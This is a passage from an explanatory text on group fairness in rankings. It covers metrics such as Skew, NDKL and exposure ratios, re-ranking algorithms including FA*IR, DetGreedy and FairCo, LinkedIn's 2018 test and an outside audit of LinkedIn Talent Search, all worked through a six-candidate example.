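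MinSkew@k is the lowest Skew of any group, here −0.69, and measures how far the worst-off group falls short of its target share. Both measures depend on k. The women's Skew is zero at k = 6, because the list includes the whole pool, and undefined at k = 3, because the top three include no women and zero has no logarithm.

Normalized discounted KL divergence (NDKL) avoids the choice of k by combining every possible cutoff. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

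KL at cutoff i = Σ (group's share of the top i × ln(group's share of the top i ÷ target share))

NDKL = Σ (position weight of i × KL at i) ÷ Σ (position weight of i)

The sum in the first formula runs over groups, and those in the second run over cutoffs. A group with no places contributes zero to the first sum. For the six candidates, the divergence is 0.69 at each of the first three cutoffs, where everyone ranked so far is a man, and 0.13, 0.02 and 0 at the last three. The weighted average is 0.47. Researchers still use NDKL, for example in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026).

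Half the L1 distance is easier to interpret:

half-L1 = ½ × Σ |group's actual share − group's target share|

In the top four, the distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25, so a quarter of the places, here one, would have to go to someone from the other group to match the target. Meta applies this measure to advertisements and calls it delivery variance.

### Measures that weight places by attention

Skew@k and half-L1 treat first place and fourth place alike. Exposure measures add up position weights instead. The exposure ratio divides one group's mean exposure by the other's, and its merit-adjusted version first divides each group's exposure by its mean merit:

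exposure ratio = women's mean exposure ÷ men's mean exposure = 0.391 ÷ 0.710 = 0.55

merit-adjusted ratio = (0.391 ÷ 0.78) ÷ (0.710 ÷ 0.81) = 0.57

If merit explained the gap, the second ratio would be 1. The adjustment moves it by only 0.02, so the difference in scores accounts for very little of the difference in exposure.

Diaz and colleagues work with expected exposure, the average exposure an item would receive if the system answered the same request many times. They hold that items of equal relevance should have equal expected exposure. An ideal system would therefore shuffle all the relevant items at the top of the list on every request, and the exposure each item receives from that system is its target. The error is

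error = Σ (expected exposure − target exposure)²

If all six candidates are equally suitable, the target for each is the average position weight, 0.551. (This is close to the exposure ratio only by coincidence.) The original list has an error of 0.29, as does every other fixed order, because each assigns the same six weights to the six candidates. Only a stochastic ranking, which draws the order at random, can have a lower error.

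Expanding the square splits the error into a part that grows as exposure becomes more concentrated, a part that shrinks as more exposure goes to relevant items, and a constant. Shuffling the entire catalog for every request would do very well on the first part but very badly on the second. To apply the measure to groups, Diaz and colleagues add up each group's exposure and compare the totals with a group target, which may be equal shares, population shares or shares of merit.

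The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, requires no target. With n items sorted from least to most exposed, and xⱼ the exposure of the j-th,

Gini = Σ (2j − n − 1) × xⱼ ÷ (n × Σ xⱼ)

It is 0 when all items have equal exposure and approaches 1 when a single item out of many has all of it.

The table applies these measures to four rankings of the same six people, with a 50% target for each group. It gives the group version of expected exposure.

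| Measure | By score: M M M W W W | Alternating: M W M W M W | M W W W M M | Women first: W W W M M M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's Skew@4 | −0.69 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| MinSkew@4 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Half-L1, top four | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| NDKL | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Exposure ratio, women to men | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.82 |
| Merit-adjusted ratio | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.89 |
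| Expected-exposure error, groups | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Gini, individuals | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The alternating list is perfect by the measures that count places in the top four, yet the women get 25% less exposure than the men because a man comes first in every pair. The third list comes closer to equal exposure than any other fixed order, but its half-L1 distance from the target in the top four is the same as the original list's. Tuning a ranking to improve one of these measures may therefore make another worse.

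### How the scores mislead

Several of these measures do not show which group is disadvantaged. NDKL is 0.47 whether the men or the women come first, and MinSkew and half-L1 are also the same for both lists. An average of NDKL over many searches therefore does not show whether a platform favors men in every search or favors men in half of them and women in the other half. Geyik and colleagues point out this weakness and recommend looking at each group's Skew as well.

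A short list limits which NDKL values are possible. NDKL reaches zero only if the list's makeup matches the target at every cutoff, including the first, where the list is one person. For three men and three women, the lowest possible NDKL is 0.22, which an alternating list achieves. An alternating list of ten has an NDKL of 0.16, so it looks fairer, although both lists are as balanced as they can be.

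The problem is worse for small groups. If a group has a target of 3%, Skew for a list of ten is undefined when the list includes none of its members and 1.20 when it includes one. Geyik and colleagues note that the formula may need an adjustment to avoid the logarithm of zero. Replacing a zero share with 1% gives a Skew of −1.10, while replacing it with 0.1% gives −3.40. If many searches return nobody from the group, the reported average will depend mainly on the replacement value.

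Half-L1 can also be small when a ranking leaves out a small group entirely. If a group with a 5% target receives no places, half-L1 is 0.05, the same as when a group with a 50% target receives 45%. *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (2022) found that several existing metrics can be close to their best value when a ranking disadvantages a small minority, so people who rely on them may miss discrimination. Most of the metrics it examined had only some of the properties it considered desirable.

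*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) tests another family of measures, which assess fairness for individual items using stored data instead of live traffic. It doesn't cover measures for groups of items, so it provides no direct evidence about Skew or NDKL, but both share some of the flaws found in the individual-item measures.

One flaw is that the best or worst value may be out of reach. Imagine a shop with 1,000 products and ten users, each of whom sees ten products. At most 100 products can appear. If no product appears twice, the Gini coefficient is 0.90. If every user sees the same ten products, it is 0.99. The fairest possible result looks terrible and differs little from the least fair one. Rampisela's remedy is to rescale each measure so that the best attainable result becomes one end of the scale and the worst becomes the other:

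rescaled score = (score − lowest attainable) ÷ (highest attainable − lowest attainable)

This works for several measures, but for others nobody has found a formula for the attainable limits.

Another measure counts the items that appear at least as often as they would if all places were divided equally, rounded down to a whole number. In the same shop, an equal division gives each product a tenth of a place, which rounds down to zero. Every product then passes, even those that are never shown, so any set of recommendations gets a perfect score. A company could therefore meet a fairness requirement based on this measure without changing its system.

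Rampisela then ran seven recommenders on six datasets of music, films, books and shopping. An entropy measure in its original form was always undefined, because it includes the logarithm of zero whenever some item is never recommended. A second measure, based on how far each user's exposure to each item differs from random exposure, had the same value for every recommender on a given dataset. As in the six-candidate example, where every fixed order has the same individual error, this happens because each user's list assigns the same set of position weights, whichever items receive them.

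Even the measures that worked suggested very different levels of fairness. On the music data, one recommender scored 0.13 on an index where 1 is fairest, 0.68 on the share of items that reached at least one user's top ten, and 0.000019 on a measure where 0 is fairest. A reader could conclude from these scores that the recommender is very unfair, moderately fair or almost perfectly fair. Most of the measures still ranked the seven recommenders similarly, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 1 on the music data. These measures are therefore more trustworthy for comparing two systems on the same data than for judging one system alone.

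The comparisons also indicate that exposure can be spread more widely with little loss of accuracy. The most accurate recommender on the music data put 43% of the catalog in at least one top-ten list. Another reached 68%, with accuracy only about 2% lower.

Group averages can conceal differences between individuals. In Rampisela's example with two groups of users, the Gini coefficient for recommendation quality is 0.037 between the groups and 0.446 across individual users. The two averages are close, but within each group some users get good recommendations and others get poor ones. In tests of eight recommenders on three datasets, no group measure consistently ranked the recommenders in the same order as a measure for individuals.

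Individual scores can also hide differences between groups. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, consider a job site where some vacancies pay well and others badly. Suppose every user is equally suited to two jobs, one better paid than the other, and the site must put one first. It could choose at random once for each user, or always show men the better-paid job first and women the worse-paid one. The average individual error is the same under both policies. Wu and colleagues therefore extend expected exposure to groups of users and items, and compare how much attention each group of jobs receives from each group of users. By that measure, only the second policy has a large error.

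### When exposure harms the people who receive it

So far, more exposure has counted as a benefit. Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Exposure*, study a case where it can be a cost. Dating and messaging platforms are introducing AI agents that start conversations on behalf of their users, and software must decide whom the agents contact. Some people welcome such a message and others don't, so the paper measures both contact and unwanted contact:

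burden on a group = share of the group the agents contact × chance that a contact is unwelcome

If the agents contact equal shares of two groups, the burdens are equal only when the people contacted in one group are as willing as those in the other. Suppose the agents contact 10% of each group, and 30% of these contacts are unwelcome in one group and 18% in the other. Unwelcome contacts then reach 3% of the first group and 1.8% of the second, a ratio of about 1.7. To equalize the burdens, the agents would have to contact a smaller share of the less willing group, which would make exposure unequal.

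The size of the conflict depends on how willingness varies. In a survey of 2,499 active users of a dating platform, women's willingness to be approached by an agent was 0.30 standard deviations below men's. Leshchikova and colleagues use this survey to calculate what would happen if the platform always chose the most willing people in each group.

| Share of all users contacted | Women's burden relative to men's, at equal contact rates | Women's contact rate relative to men's, at equal burden | Welcome contacts lost by equalizing contact rates |
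|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.69 | 0.70 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 1.13 | 0.91 | 0.2% |

The platform gives up very little by equalizing contact rates. Choosing between two kinds of fairness is harder, and the choice matters most when the agents contact few people, because the platform must then go further down the list of willing women than the list of willing men to reach the same share.

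Noisier scores for one group can make this worse. As in the earlier example of a college that applies a cutoff to raw scores, the noise puts more of the group's members above a high cutoff, and here some of them don't want to be contacted. This increases both the group's exposure and its burden, so an auditor who looked only at exposure might record an improvement.

The percentages come from survey answers and a model, not from messages sent on a live platform, and two of the paper's four authors work for a company, Fleamily. The paper is also about people who receive messages, whereas a provider usually wants to be seen. But providers can have mixed interests too. On a dating site the ranked items are people, and a higher position may bring them more unwelcome messages as well as more welcome ones. A small seller may get more orders than it can fill. An equal share of exposure may be the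 wrong target in these cases, and the platform would have to ask the providers or record what happened after people saw them to find out, because positions alone don't show it.

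## Re-ranking each list to fixed group proportions

The most direct way to meet a target distribution is to rearrange every list until each group has its share of the places. An algorithm can do this after the scoring model has finished, using only the scores, each person's group and the target. The top of the list has to match the target too, because few people read to the end. In January 2017, the top 40 results for "economist" on XING, a career site for mostly German-speaking countries, were 27% women, but the top ten included only one woman. Researchers therefore apply the target to every prefix of the list, meaning the first place, the first two, the first three and so on.

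### FA\*IR's minimum for every prefix

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017) collected the XING results for *FA\*IR*, which proposes a test that every prefix must pass. The test compares the list with one made by tossing a weighted coin for each place. The coin gives the place to the protected group, the one the rule is meant to help, with probability p, the target share. A prefix of k places with x protected candidates passes if

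chance of x or fewer successes in k tosses > α

where α is the significance level, 10% in their experiments. With a 50% target for women, three places without a woman pass, because three tosses of a fair coin produce that result 12.5% of the time. Four places without a woman fail, because the chance is only 6.25%. The list therefore needs at least one woman in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine.

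These minimums are lenient. Sorting the six candidates by score puts three men above three women, and this ranking passes the test at every prefix even though the women's mean exposure is 45% lower than the men's. With a 20% target, the test doesn't require anyone from the protected group until rank 11, because ten tosses produce no successes 10.7% of the time.

Testing many prefixes also makes false alarms more likely. With a 10% threshold at each prefix, a ten-place list made by tossing a fair coin fails at least one test about 13% of the time, and longer lists fail more often. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by lowering the threshold for each prefix until a coin-tossed list fails only 10% of the time overall. For a list of 100 with a 50% target, the threshold becomes 2.07%, and the first woman is required by sixth place instead of fourth.

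The FA\*IR algorithm builds a list that passes its fairness test. It sorts the protected candidates and everyone else separately by score, then fills the places from the top. If the test requires another protected candidate at a given rank, the algorithm takes the best one remaining. Otherwise it takes the best remaining candidate from either group. The test sets a minimum for the protected group but no maximum, so a protected group with high scores can take more than its target.

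In one experiment, the researchers ranked 18,000 people by scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, as if to choose 1,000 of the lowest-risk people for a pardon. African Americans were 51% of the people in the data but 25% of the top 1,000 by score. With a 50% target, FA\*IR raised their share to 46%. The share stayed below the target because the corrected test accepts about 463 protected candidates in a list of 1,000. The list kept 98.6% of its usefulness. Among people who stayed on the list, the largest drop was 319 places.

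### DetGreedy's floors and ceilings

LinkedIn's engineers wanted lists that stayed closer to the target, and a rule that was easier to explain than a significance test. Their algorithm, DetGreedy, gives every group a minimum and a maximum number of places at each rank k:

floor = p × k, rounded down

ceiling = p × k, rounded up

The floor guarantees a group its share. Because the shares add up to 100%, a group that exceeded its own share would take places from others, so each group also has a ceiling. To fill rank k, DetGreedy first checks whether any group has fewer places than its floor for that rank. If so, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from those groups. If not, it takes the highest-scoring candidate from the groups still below their ceilings.

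The table shows how this works for the six candidates with a target of 50% for each group.

| Rank | Floor | Ceiling | Men and women already placed | Next candidate | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | M1 | Highest score (0.82 against 0.79) |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 | W1 | Women are below their floor |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 | M2 | Highest score (0.81 against 0.78) |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 1 | W2 | Women are below their floor |
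| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 and 2 | M3 | Highest score (0.80 against 0.77) |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 and 2 | W3 | Women are below their floor |

The result is the alternating list, which meets the rule at every prefix and reduces the list's usefulness by about 0.2%. It still gives the women 25% less exposure than the men (a mean of 0.473 against 0.629). At every odd rank, the floors and ceilings allow either a man or a woman, and the man always gets the place because his score is slightly higher. In a list of ten built the same way, the women would get 20% less exposure, and in a list of 100 about 5% less. The gap is therefore largest in short lists, or where people read only the first few results.

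Rounding affects smaller groups more. A group with a 20% target has a floor of zero until rank 5, so it can be absent from the first four places. If its members have lower scores than everyone else, DetGreedy will put them in fifth and tenth place in a list of ten. They then hold 20% of the places but receive 15% of the exposure. With a 3% target, the floor stays at zero until rank 34. LinkedIn shows recruiters 25 candidates per page, so a group of that size could be missing from the first page without violating the rule.

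### What goes wrong with four groups

DetGreedy fails if the minimum number of candidates required from two groups rises at the same rank and neither group already meets its new minimum, because only one candidate can be placed at that rank. Geyik and colleagues prove that this never happens with two or three groups if each has enough candidates, but can happen with four or more.

Suppose four groups have targets of 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and the two smaller groups have the highest-scoring candidates. At ranks 1 and 2, every floor is zero, so DetGreedy takes one candidate from each of the smaller groups. At rank 3, each larger group has a target of 1.2 places and a floor of 1, but neither has a place yet. DetGreedy can choose from only one of them, so the other stays below its floor until rank 4.

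A conflict requires at least four groups. Just before DetGreedy fills rank k, the groups' exact targets for the first k places add up to k, but only k − 1 places have been filled, so the groups are one place short in total. In a conflict, two groups are each at least one place short, so the remaining groups must together be at least one place ahead of their targets. The ceiling keeps each group less than one place ahead, so it takes at least two remaining groups to reach a full place.

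A company that wants to balance two characteristics at once often has four or more groups. LinkedIn's method can treat each combination of gender and age band as a group, so three gender categories and three age bands would make nine groups. Geyik and colleagues therefore propose three other algorithms.

When every group has reached its floor, DetCons chooses the group whose floor will rise soonest, regardless of score. In the paper's example, the targets are 55%, 30% and 15%, and the first nine places hold five, three and one members of the three groups. The second group has already reached its ceiling for rank 10. The first group will need a sixth place by rank 11, and the third will need a second place by rank 14. DetCons therefore fills rank 10 from the first group, whereas DetGreedy would choose between the first and third groups by score.

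DetRelaxed makes the same calculation but rounds each deadline up to a whole rank. If several groups have the same deadline, it picks the highest-scoring candidate from those groups, so it gives up less usefulness than DetCons.

DetConstSort can reorder candidates it has already placed. It moves down the ranks until at least one group's floor rises, then adds the next candidate from each such group to the end of the list. It moves each new candidate up past lower-scoring ones, unless this would push one of them so low that their group misses its floor. Geyik and colleagues prove that it meets every floor for any number of groups.

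The paper does not prove that DetCons and DetRelaxed always meet every group's floor when there are four or more groups, but neither algorithm missed a floor in its simulations. The simulations ran a million ranking tasks for each number of groups from two to ten, with random targets and lists of 100. DetGreedy missed floors more often as the number of groups rose, but its lists were the most useful. Every group's scores came from the same distribution, so the simulations do not show how much usefulness the algorithms would lose when one group tends to score lower, which is when a platform would most want to use them.

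None of the variants helps the six candidates much. With two groups at 50% each, the floors require one man and one woman in every successive pair of places, so an algorithm can only change who comes first within each pair.

### LinkedIn's test in 2018

According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn’s job-matching AI was biased. The company’s solution?* (2021), LinkedIn found that its recommendation algorithms ranked people partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or answer a recruiter. Men often pursue new openings more aggressively than women, so the system referred more of them, which gave LinkedIn a reason to correct its rankings.

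Geyik and colleagues chose to re-rank the results instead of retraining the model. The re-ranking step works with any model, so engineers can replace the model without redesigning the step. They can also run it after business rules, such as one that removes candidates who already work for the recruiter's company. Geyik and colleagues found it harder to remove bias from the training data, because other information in a profile can reveal a person's gender.

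LinkedIn's engineers built a system for Recruiter, the company's paid search tool for employers, that sets its target proportions from the gender makeup of the qualified pool, using an inferred gender for each person. They argued that this also gives recruiters a consistent picture, since a recruiter who knows the gender makeup of a talent pool will see the same makeup in the top results. The system scores candidates in two stages and runs the re-ranking algorithm DetGreedy after each one. If DetGreedy ran only at the end, it couldn't restore women whom the first stage had dropped.

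LinkedIn tested the system for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw re-ranked lists, and the rest saw lists sorted by the model's scores.

| Measure | Sorted by score | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which every prefix met the floors | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the first 100 places | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages that recruiters sent | baseline | within 1%, not significant |
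| Messages that candidates answered positively | baseline | within 1%, not significant |

The share of representative searches nearly tripled. MinSkew, which measures on a logarithmic scale how far the worst-off group falls short of its target share, rose from the equivalent of 77% of that share to 99%. LinkedIn then extended the system to all Recruiter users worldwide.

The first two rows are weak evidence that women benefited. DetGreedy sets group shares directly, so a large improvement in those shares mainly shows that the software worked as designed. With two groups and enough candidates, it should meet the floors in every search. The message counts are better evidence of whether re-ranking made the results less useful, because the algorithm does not control them. They suggest that recruiters found the candidates about as useful after re-ranking as before, which fits the small loss of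 usefulness in the six-candidate example.

But the paper reports only total messages and does not break them down by gender. The totals could have stayed the same because recruiters wrote to more women and fewer men, or because they skipped the women whom DetGreedy had moved up. The test did not compare hires by gender either. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju later addressed that question more directly by using DetGreedy in an experiment on hiring choices.

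### An outside audit

For several years, the only published figures on LinkedIn's re-ranking came from LinkedIn. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) audited the rankings without the company's permission or knowledge. The paper appeared in November 2025 and later at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

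The full Recruiter product is available only to established companies and costs many thousands of dollars a year, so the team used Recruiter Lite, which costs $170 a month. Lite hides the profiles of people more than three connections away from the account holder. It also shows at most 1,000 results per search and 2,000 different candidates per day. The team collected rankings of about 26,000 people from 78 searches, all made from New York State between December 2024 and May 2025.

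Forty of the searches were for job titles such as "civil engineer" or "paralegal" in the New York City area. The team collected the first 200 results on five consecutive days, and later repeated the collection to get more detailed profiles. For the other 38, they used real job advertisements and a language model to write narrower searches, then adjusted these by hand until each returned no more than about 1,000 people, so that they could see the whole pool and calculate the target that DetGreedy should have used. They also repeated many of these searches over five days.

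To label gender, the team looked up each first name in US Social Security records and assigned the gender more common for that name. Two commercial services handled most of the names missing from the records, and 2.3% of people remained unlabeled. The labels matched the researchers' own judgment in 95% of the 5,700 profiles they checked by hand. Race labels were much less reliable, matching human judgment only 72% of the time even with just two categories, non-Hispanic white and other. The audit found no consistent racial pattern, but with labels this poor it could easily have missed one.

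The gender pattern was clearer. In nearly all the narrower searches, women made up a smaller share of the first 25 results than of the pool. The gap shrank further down the list and almost disappeared after about 75 results. Searches by job title varied more with the occupation. Women were under-represented in the early results for software developers, civil engineers and construction managers, while men were under-represented for human resources managers and interior designers. These gaps were larger when the team used national employment figures as the target instead of the makeup of the first 200 results.

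The team then averaged MinSkew over 72 searches with at least 100 candidates and few hidden profiles, and compared the result with the −0.011 LinkedIn had reported.

| Places examined | Average MinSkew | Equivalent share of the target |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
| First 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
| First 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
| First 100 | −0.213 | 81% |

All four values are significantly lower than the −0.011 that LinkedIn measured with re-ranking. The last is closer to the −0.259 it measured without re-ranking, though the two studies used different searches.

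Much of this shortfall is not specific to women. MinSkew takes the lower of the two groups' values in each search, so random variation in either direction makes it more negative. When the auditors put the same candidates in random order, women's average Skew was −0.072 in the first 100 places. Average MinSkew for the shuffled lists was therefore at most −0.072, which is also below −0.011.

A better test of bias is whether women do worse in LinkedIn's order than in random order. In the first 25 places of the narrower searches, women's share was 4.6 percentage points below their share of the pool, compared with 2.7 points in random order. That difference of about two points is half a place in the first 25. For men, the shortfall was 1.1 points in LinkedIn's order and 3.1 in random order. Both groups can fall short at once, probably because some people have no gender label. Results varied widely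 between searches, so these averages are imprecise. The audit is reasonable evidence that women tended to appear somewhat lower than men, but the average effect was much smaller than one would infer from the MinSkew values.

### Women's places were less stable

A recruiter may repeat a search over several days before contacting anyone. Behzad and colleagues therefore measured churn, the share of a group's members in the top places on one day who are no longer there on a later day. The table shows average churn in the first 25 places.

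| Searches and interval | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Job titles, next day | 39% | 34% |
| Job titles, four days later | 81% | 73% |
| Narrower searches, next day | 45% | 38% |
| Narrower searches, four days later | 71% | 66% |

After adjusting for the number of days between rankings, the team found that men's churn was 7.1 percentage points lower in the first 25 places and 3.7 points lower in the first 50. They found no significant difference in the first 75 or 100, and no relationship between churn and group size.

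Whether this harms women is less clear. With high churn, more women appear on the first page over a week, but each stays for less time. That would hurt them if recruiters tend to contact people they have seen several times, and might help them if recruiters decide at first sight. Some candidates may also have left the list because they found a job, which the auditors could not observe.

LinkedIn's published rule, DetGreedy, fixes how many women are in each prefix but not which ones, so it sets no limit on churn. Recruiters who repeat a search want to see new people, so LinkedIn may have good reason to keep churn high, but it has less obvious reason to let churn differ between men and women.

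### Whether LinkedIn still re-ranks

Some disparity at early ranks is unavoidable because a place can't be divided between people. The auditors corrected for this by subtracting the smallest possible Skew at each rank, and women's Skew at the top of the list was still well below −0.011.

This correction doesn't fully account for how DetGreedy rounds. With a 40% target, women are due 1.6 of the first four places, and the rule allows either one or two. Two is closer to the target and gives a Skew of 0.22, so the correction subtracts 0.22. If men have higher scores, DetGreedy places only one woman, for a Skew of −0.47. The corrected value is −0.25 even though the list complies with the rule. Behzad and colleagues describe DetGreedy as never comparing scores between groups, but the published algorithm does so whenever the floors leave it a choice, so rounding can favor the same group across many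 searches.

Rounding explains much less by the end of the first page. A group with a 30% target is due 7.5 of the first 25 places and must have at least seven, so its Skew can be no lower than about −0.07. The average MinSkew of −0.360 would mean that group had only about five places. If LinkedIn had been applying DetGreedy to the pool the auditors saw, with the same gender labels, only very small groups could have had values this low.

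However, LinkedIn may have used a different candidate pool or different gender labels. It could have counted people whose profiles Recruiter Lite hides, and it infers gender by its own method. If the auditors labeled even one woman in a list of 25 as a man, the measured Skew would be noticeably lower. Recruiter Lite may also rank people differently from the full product that LinkedIn tested in 2018.

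Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still uses some re-ranking based on demographic groups, because the disparities are smaller further down the list. This is weak evidence, because any list becomes more like its pool as it includes more of the pool, even without re-ranking, and many of the pools in the audit had fewer than 200 people. In their discussion of race, the auditors note that similar scores across groups could produce the same pattern. A stronger sign of DetGreedy would be that no group is a whole place short of its target at any rank, but the results do not fit that.

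The auditors also acknowledge that their searches may not resemble those of real recruiters, who often refine a search after looking at the first results. LinkedIn's spam detection and identity checks prevented them from testing the ranking with invented profiles that differed only in gender.

LinkedIn's published approach to fairness has changed since 2019. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (Yu and Saint-Jacques, 2022), which had one author who worked at LinkedIn, proposes a test of whether equally qualified candidates have equal opportunity and uses it to check two LinkedIn algorithms for gender bias. This standard differs from matching the pool, because a list can have the same share of women as the pool and still place individual women below men who are no better qualified. The alternating list does this if the six candidates are equally suitable.

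By 2023, according to Behzad and colleagues, LinkedIn was also checking predictive parity, which requires a given score to mean the same thing for every group. It was exploring corrections that do not use demographic information, and said it would use such information cautiously where justified. LinkedIn might therefore have limited or replaced DetGreedy, which needs a known or inferred group for each person.

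The company has also tried to change the pool itself with "Diversity Nudges", which alert recruiters when a search returns an unbalanced mix of men and women and suggest other skills, locations or companies to include (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*). DetGreedy can only reproduce the balance of the pool it receives, so nudges could help with an imbalance in the pool that re-ranking can't fix. The auditors saw no nudges in any of their searches.

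LinkedIn's public statements do not settle the matter. In a separate dispute over whether women's posts reach fewer people, a spokesperson told AFP that the company's algorithms "do not use gender as a ranking signal." The statement concerned posts, not job candidates. Even for candidates, a company could leave gender out of its scoring model and still use it to re-rank the results.

Since the auditors collected their data, LinkedIn has also launched Hiring Assistant 2, an AI tool with more personalization and better candidate matching, which Hutchinson (2026) reports was released in September 2026 in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot*. If recruiters let such a tool choose candidates, the order of a list may matter less than which people the tool selects. Behzad and colleagues ask LinkedIn to document its current re-ranking and to let researchers test it with artificial profiles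 that real recruiters would never see.

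## Balancing exposure across many rankings

A rule such as DetGreedy returns one order for each search, and one fixed order can't give equally good candidates equal exposure, because someone always has to come first. For the six candidates, no fixed order can even equalize the two groups' average exposure, and the best one leaves the women with 10% less than the men. But a job site answers similar searches many times, so it can vary the order to even out the exposure.

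### A linear program for choosing the orders

The site has to decide which orders to show and how often. Six candidates can appear in 720 orders and twenty in more than two quintillion, too many to compare one by one. Singh and Joachims work instead with the probability Pᵢⱼ that candidate i appears at rank j. Six candidates need only 36 of these numbers, and they are enough to calculate a list's average usefulness:

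expected usefulness = Σ (scoreᵢ × Pᵢⱼ × position weightⱼ)

The sum runs over every candidate and every rank. The method looks for the probabilities that maximize it under three conditions. Each candidate's probabilities must add up to 1, because everyone has to appear somewhere. Each rank's probabilities must also add up to 1, because only one person can hold it. Finally, the groups must have the same mean exposure, where

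exposure of candidate i = Σⱼ (Pᵢⱼ × position weightⱼ)

Since the objective and all the conditions are linear in P, this is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. One solution for the six candidates is

| Candidate | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 | Rank 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 50% | 50% | | | | |
| W1 | 50% | 50% | | | | |
| M2 | | | 50% | 50% | | |
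| W2 | | | 50% | 50% | | |
| M3 | | | | | 50% | 50% |
| W3 | | | | | 50% | 50% |

An employer needs to see a list, so the last step turns the table into complete rankings. Any such table is a weighted mix of rankings, by a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, and the mix needs at most (n − 1)² + 1 of them, or 26 for six candidates. Two are enough here: the site shows M1, W1, M2, W2, M3, W3 half the time and W1, M1, W2, M2, W3, M3 the other half. Both groups then have a mean exposure of 0.551. Average usefulness falls from 2.647 to 2.636, or about 0.4%, which is the smallest drop possible when the groups have equal exposure.

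Different mixes of rankings can produce the probabilities in the table. Showing M W W M W M half the time and W M M W M W the other half gives the same probabilities, but the groups' exposures differ by 15% in each list, compared with 25% in the lists that alternate strictly. This second mix is therefore better if a site expects few searches, because random draws may not balance out. Over four searches, there is a one in eight chance that the same group comes first every time.

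Singh and Joachims's method can also make exposure proportional to merit. For the six candidates, the site would then rank a man first about 57% of the time. A third version applies the rule to expected clicks (exposure multiplied by relevance) instead of exposure. To avoid confusing people who repeat a search, Singh and Joachims suggest linking the random draw to the user's identity, so that the same person always gets the same order. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* extends the method to sites that show only the top few of many candidates.

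None of this equalizes exposure within a group. M1's average exposure is 0.815 and M3's is only 0.372, although their scores differ by 0.02. Singh and Joachims acknowledge the problem and note that the program can treat each person as a separate group, though this adds many more conditions.

### When equal exposure is expensive

Usefulness falls by only 0.4% because the six candidates are almost equally suitable. Singh and Joachims also consider a case in which the women have relevance of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and the men have 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80. The equal-exposure rule ignores relevance, so it produces the same table, but about every second person on the list is now unsuitable and usefulness falls by 21%. If all the suitable candidates belonged to one group and the other group grew without limit, usefulness would approach zero.

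A merit-based rule avoids this loss but may be impossible to satisfy. In the same example, the men's mean relevance is about 40 times the women's, but no order of six people can give the men more than 1.82 times the women's exposure. Adding candidates to the list can help because it creates lower positions for the less relevant group.

### Keeping a running account

Random draws are fair only on average, and the linear program treats each search separately. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, propose keeping a record of what each person has received. Their rule, amortized equity of attention, requires that

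total attention so far ÷ total relevance so far

be the same for everyone, even if the totals come from different searches. They scale attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1 in every list, then measure unfairness as the sum of the absolute differences between each person's two totals.

Suppose the site first shows the six candidates in order of score. M1 has 17% of the relevance and gets 30% of the attention, while W3 has 16% of the relevance and gets 11% of the attention. For the second request, the software looks for the order that brings each candidate's total attention closest to their total relevance. One of the best orders is the reverse of the first list, with W3 on top, which is 1.5% less useful than the original. A platform can limit such losses by requiring, for example, that every list keep at least 95% of its original quality.

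The floor can also block the correction. In one simulation by Biega and colleagues, relevance fell exponentially down the list and the top place got all the attention. Any floor of 50% or more kept the software from changing the order at all. Results were better for Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, where guests' ratings served as relevance and many listings had nearly the same rating. Over 20,000 repetitions of one search, unfairness grew steadily when the software sorted by rating but did not grow significantly when it re-ranked without a floor.

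Real searches rarely repeat so regularly. In a test on about 20,000 queries to the question-and-answer network StackExchange, each author appeared in relatively few lists, so balancing their attention took longer. A job candidate may not be able to wait that long. Diaz and colleagues also object that a system balancing total exposure across searches might make up a person's shortfall in searches where that person is a poor match, so they measure exposure separately for each search.

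### FairCo's growing bonus

Biega and colleagues' method solves a large optimization problem for every request. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, replace it with a bonus. Their algorithm, FairCo, is a proportional controller, an engineering term for a mechanism whose correction is proportional to the current error. For request number t, it sorts by

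predicted relevance + λ × shortfall of the item's group

where

shortfall = (t − 1) × (highest exposure-to-merit ratio of any group − this group's ratio)

and both ratios are averages over the previous requests. Multiplying by t − 1 turns the average gap into an accumulated one, so the bonus keeps growing for as long as a group receives too little. The group with the highest ratio gets no bonus. λ sets the strength of the correction, and Morik and colleagues use 0.01.

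The table applies the rule to the six candidates, assuming that the site already knows their merit.

| Request | Bonus for each woman | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0 to 0.008 | M M M W W W |
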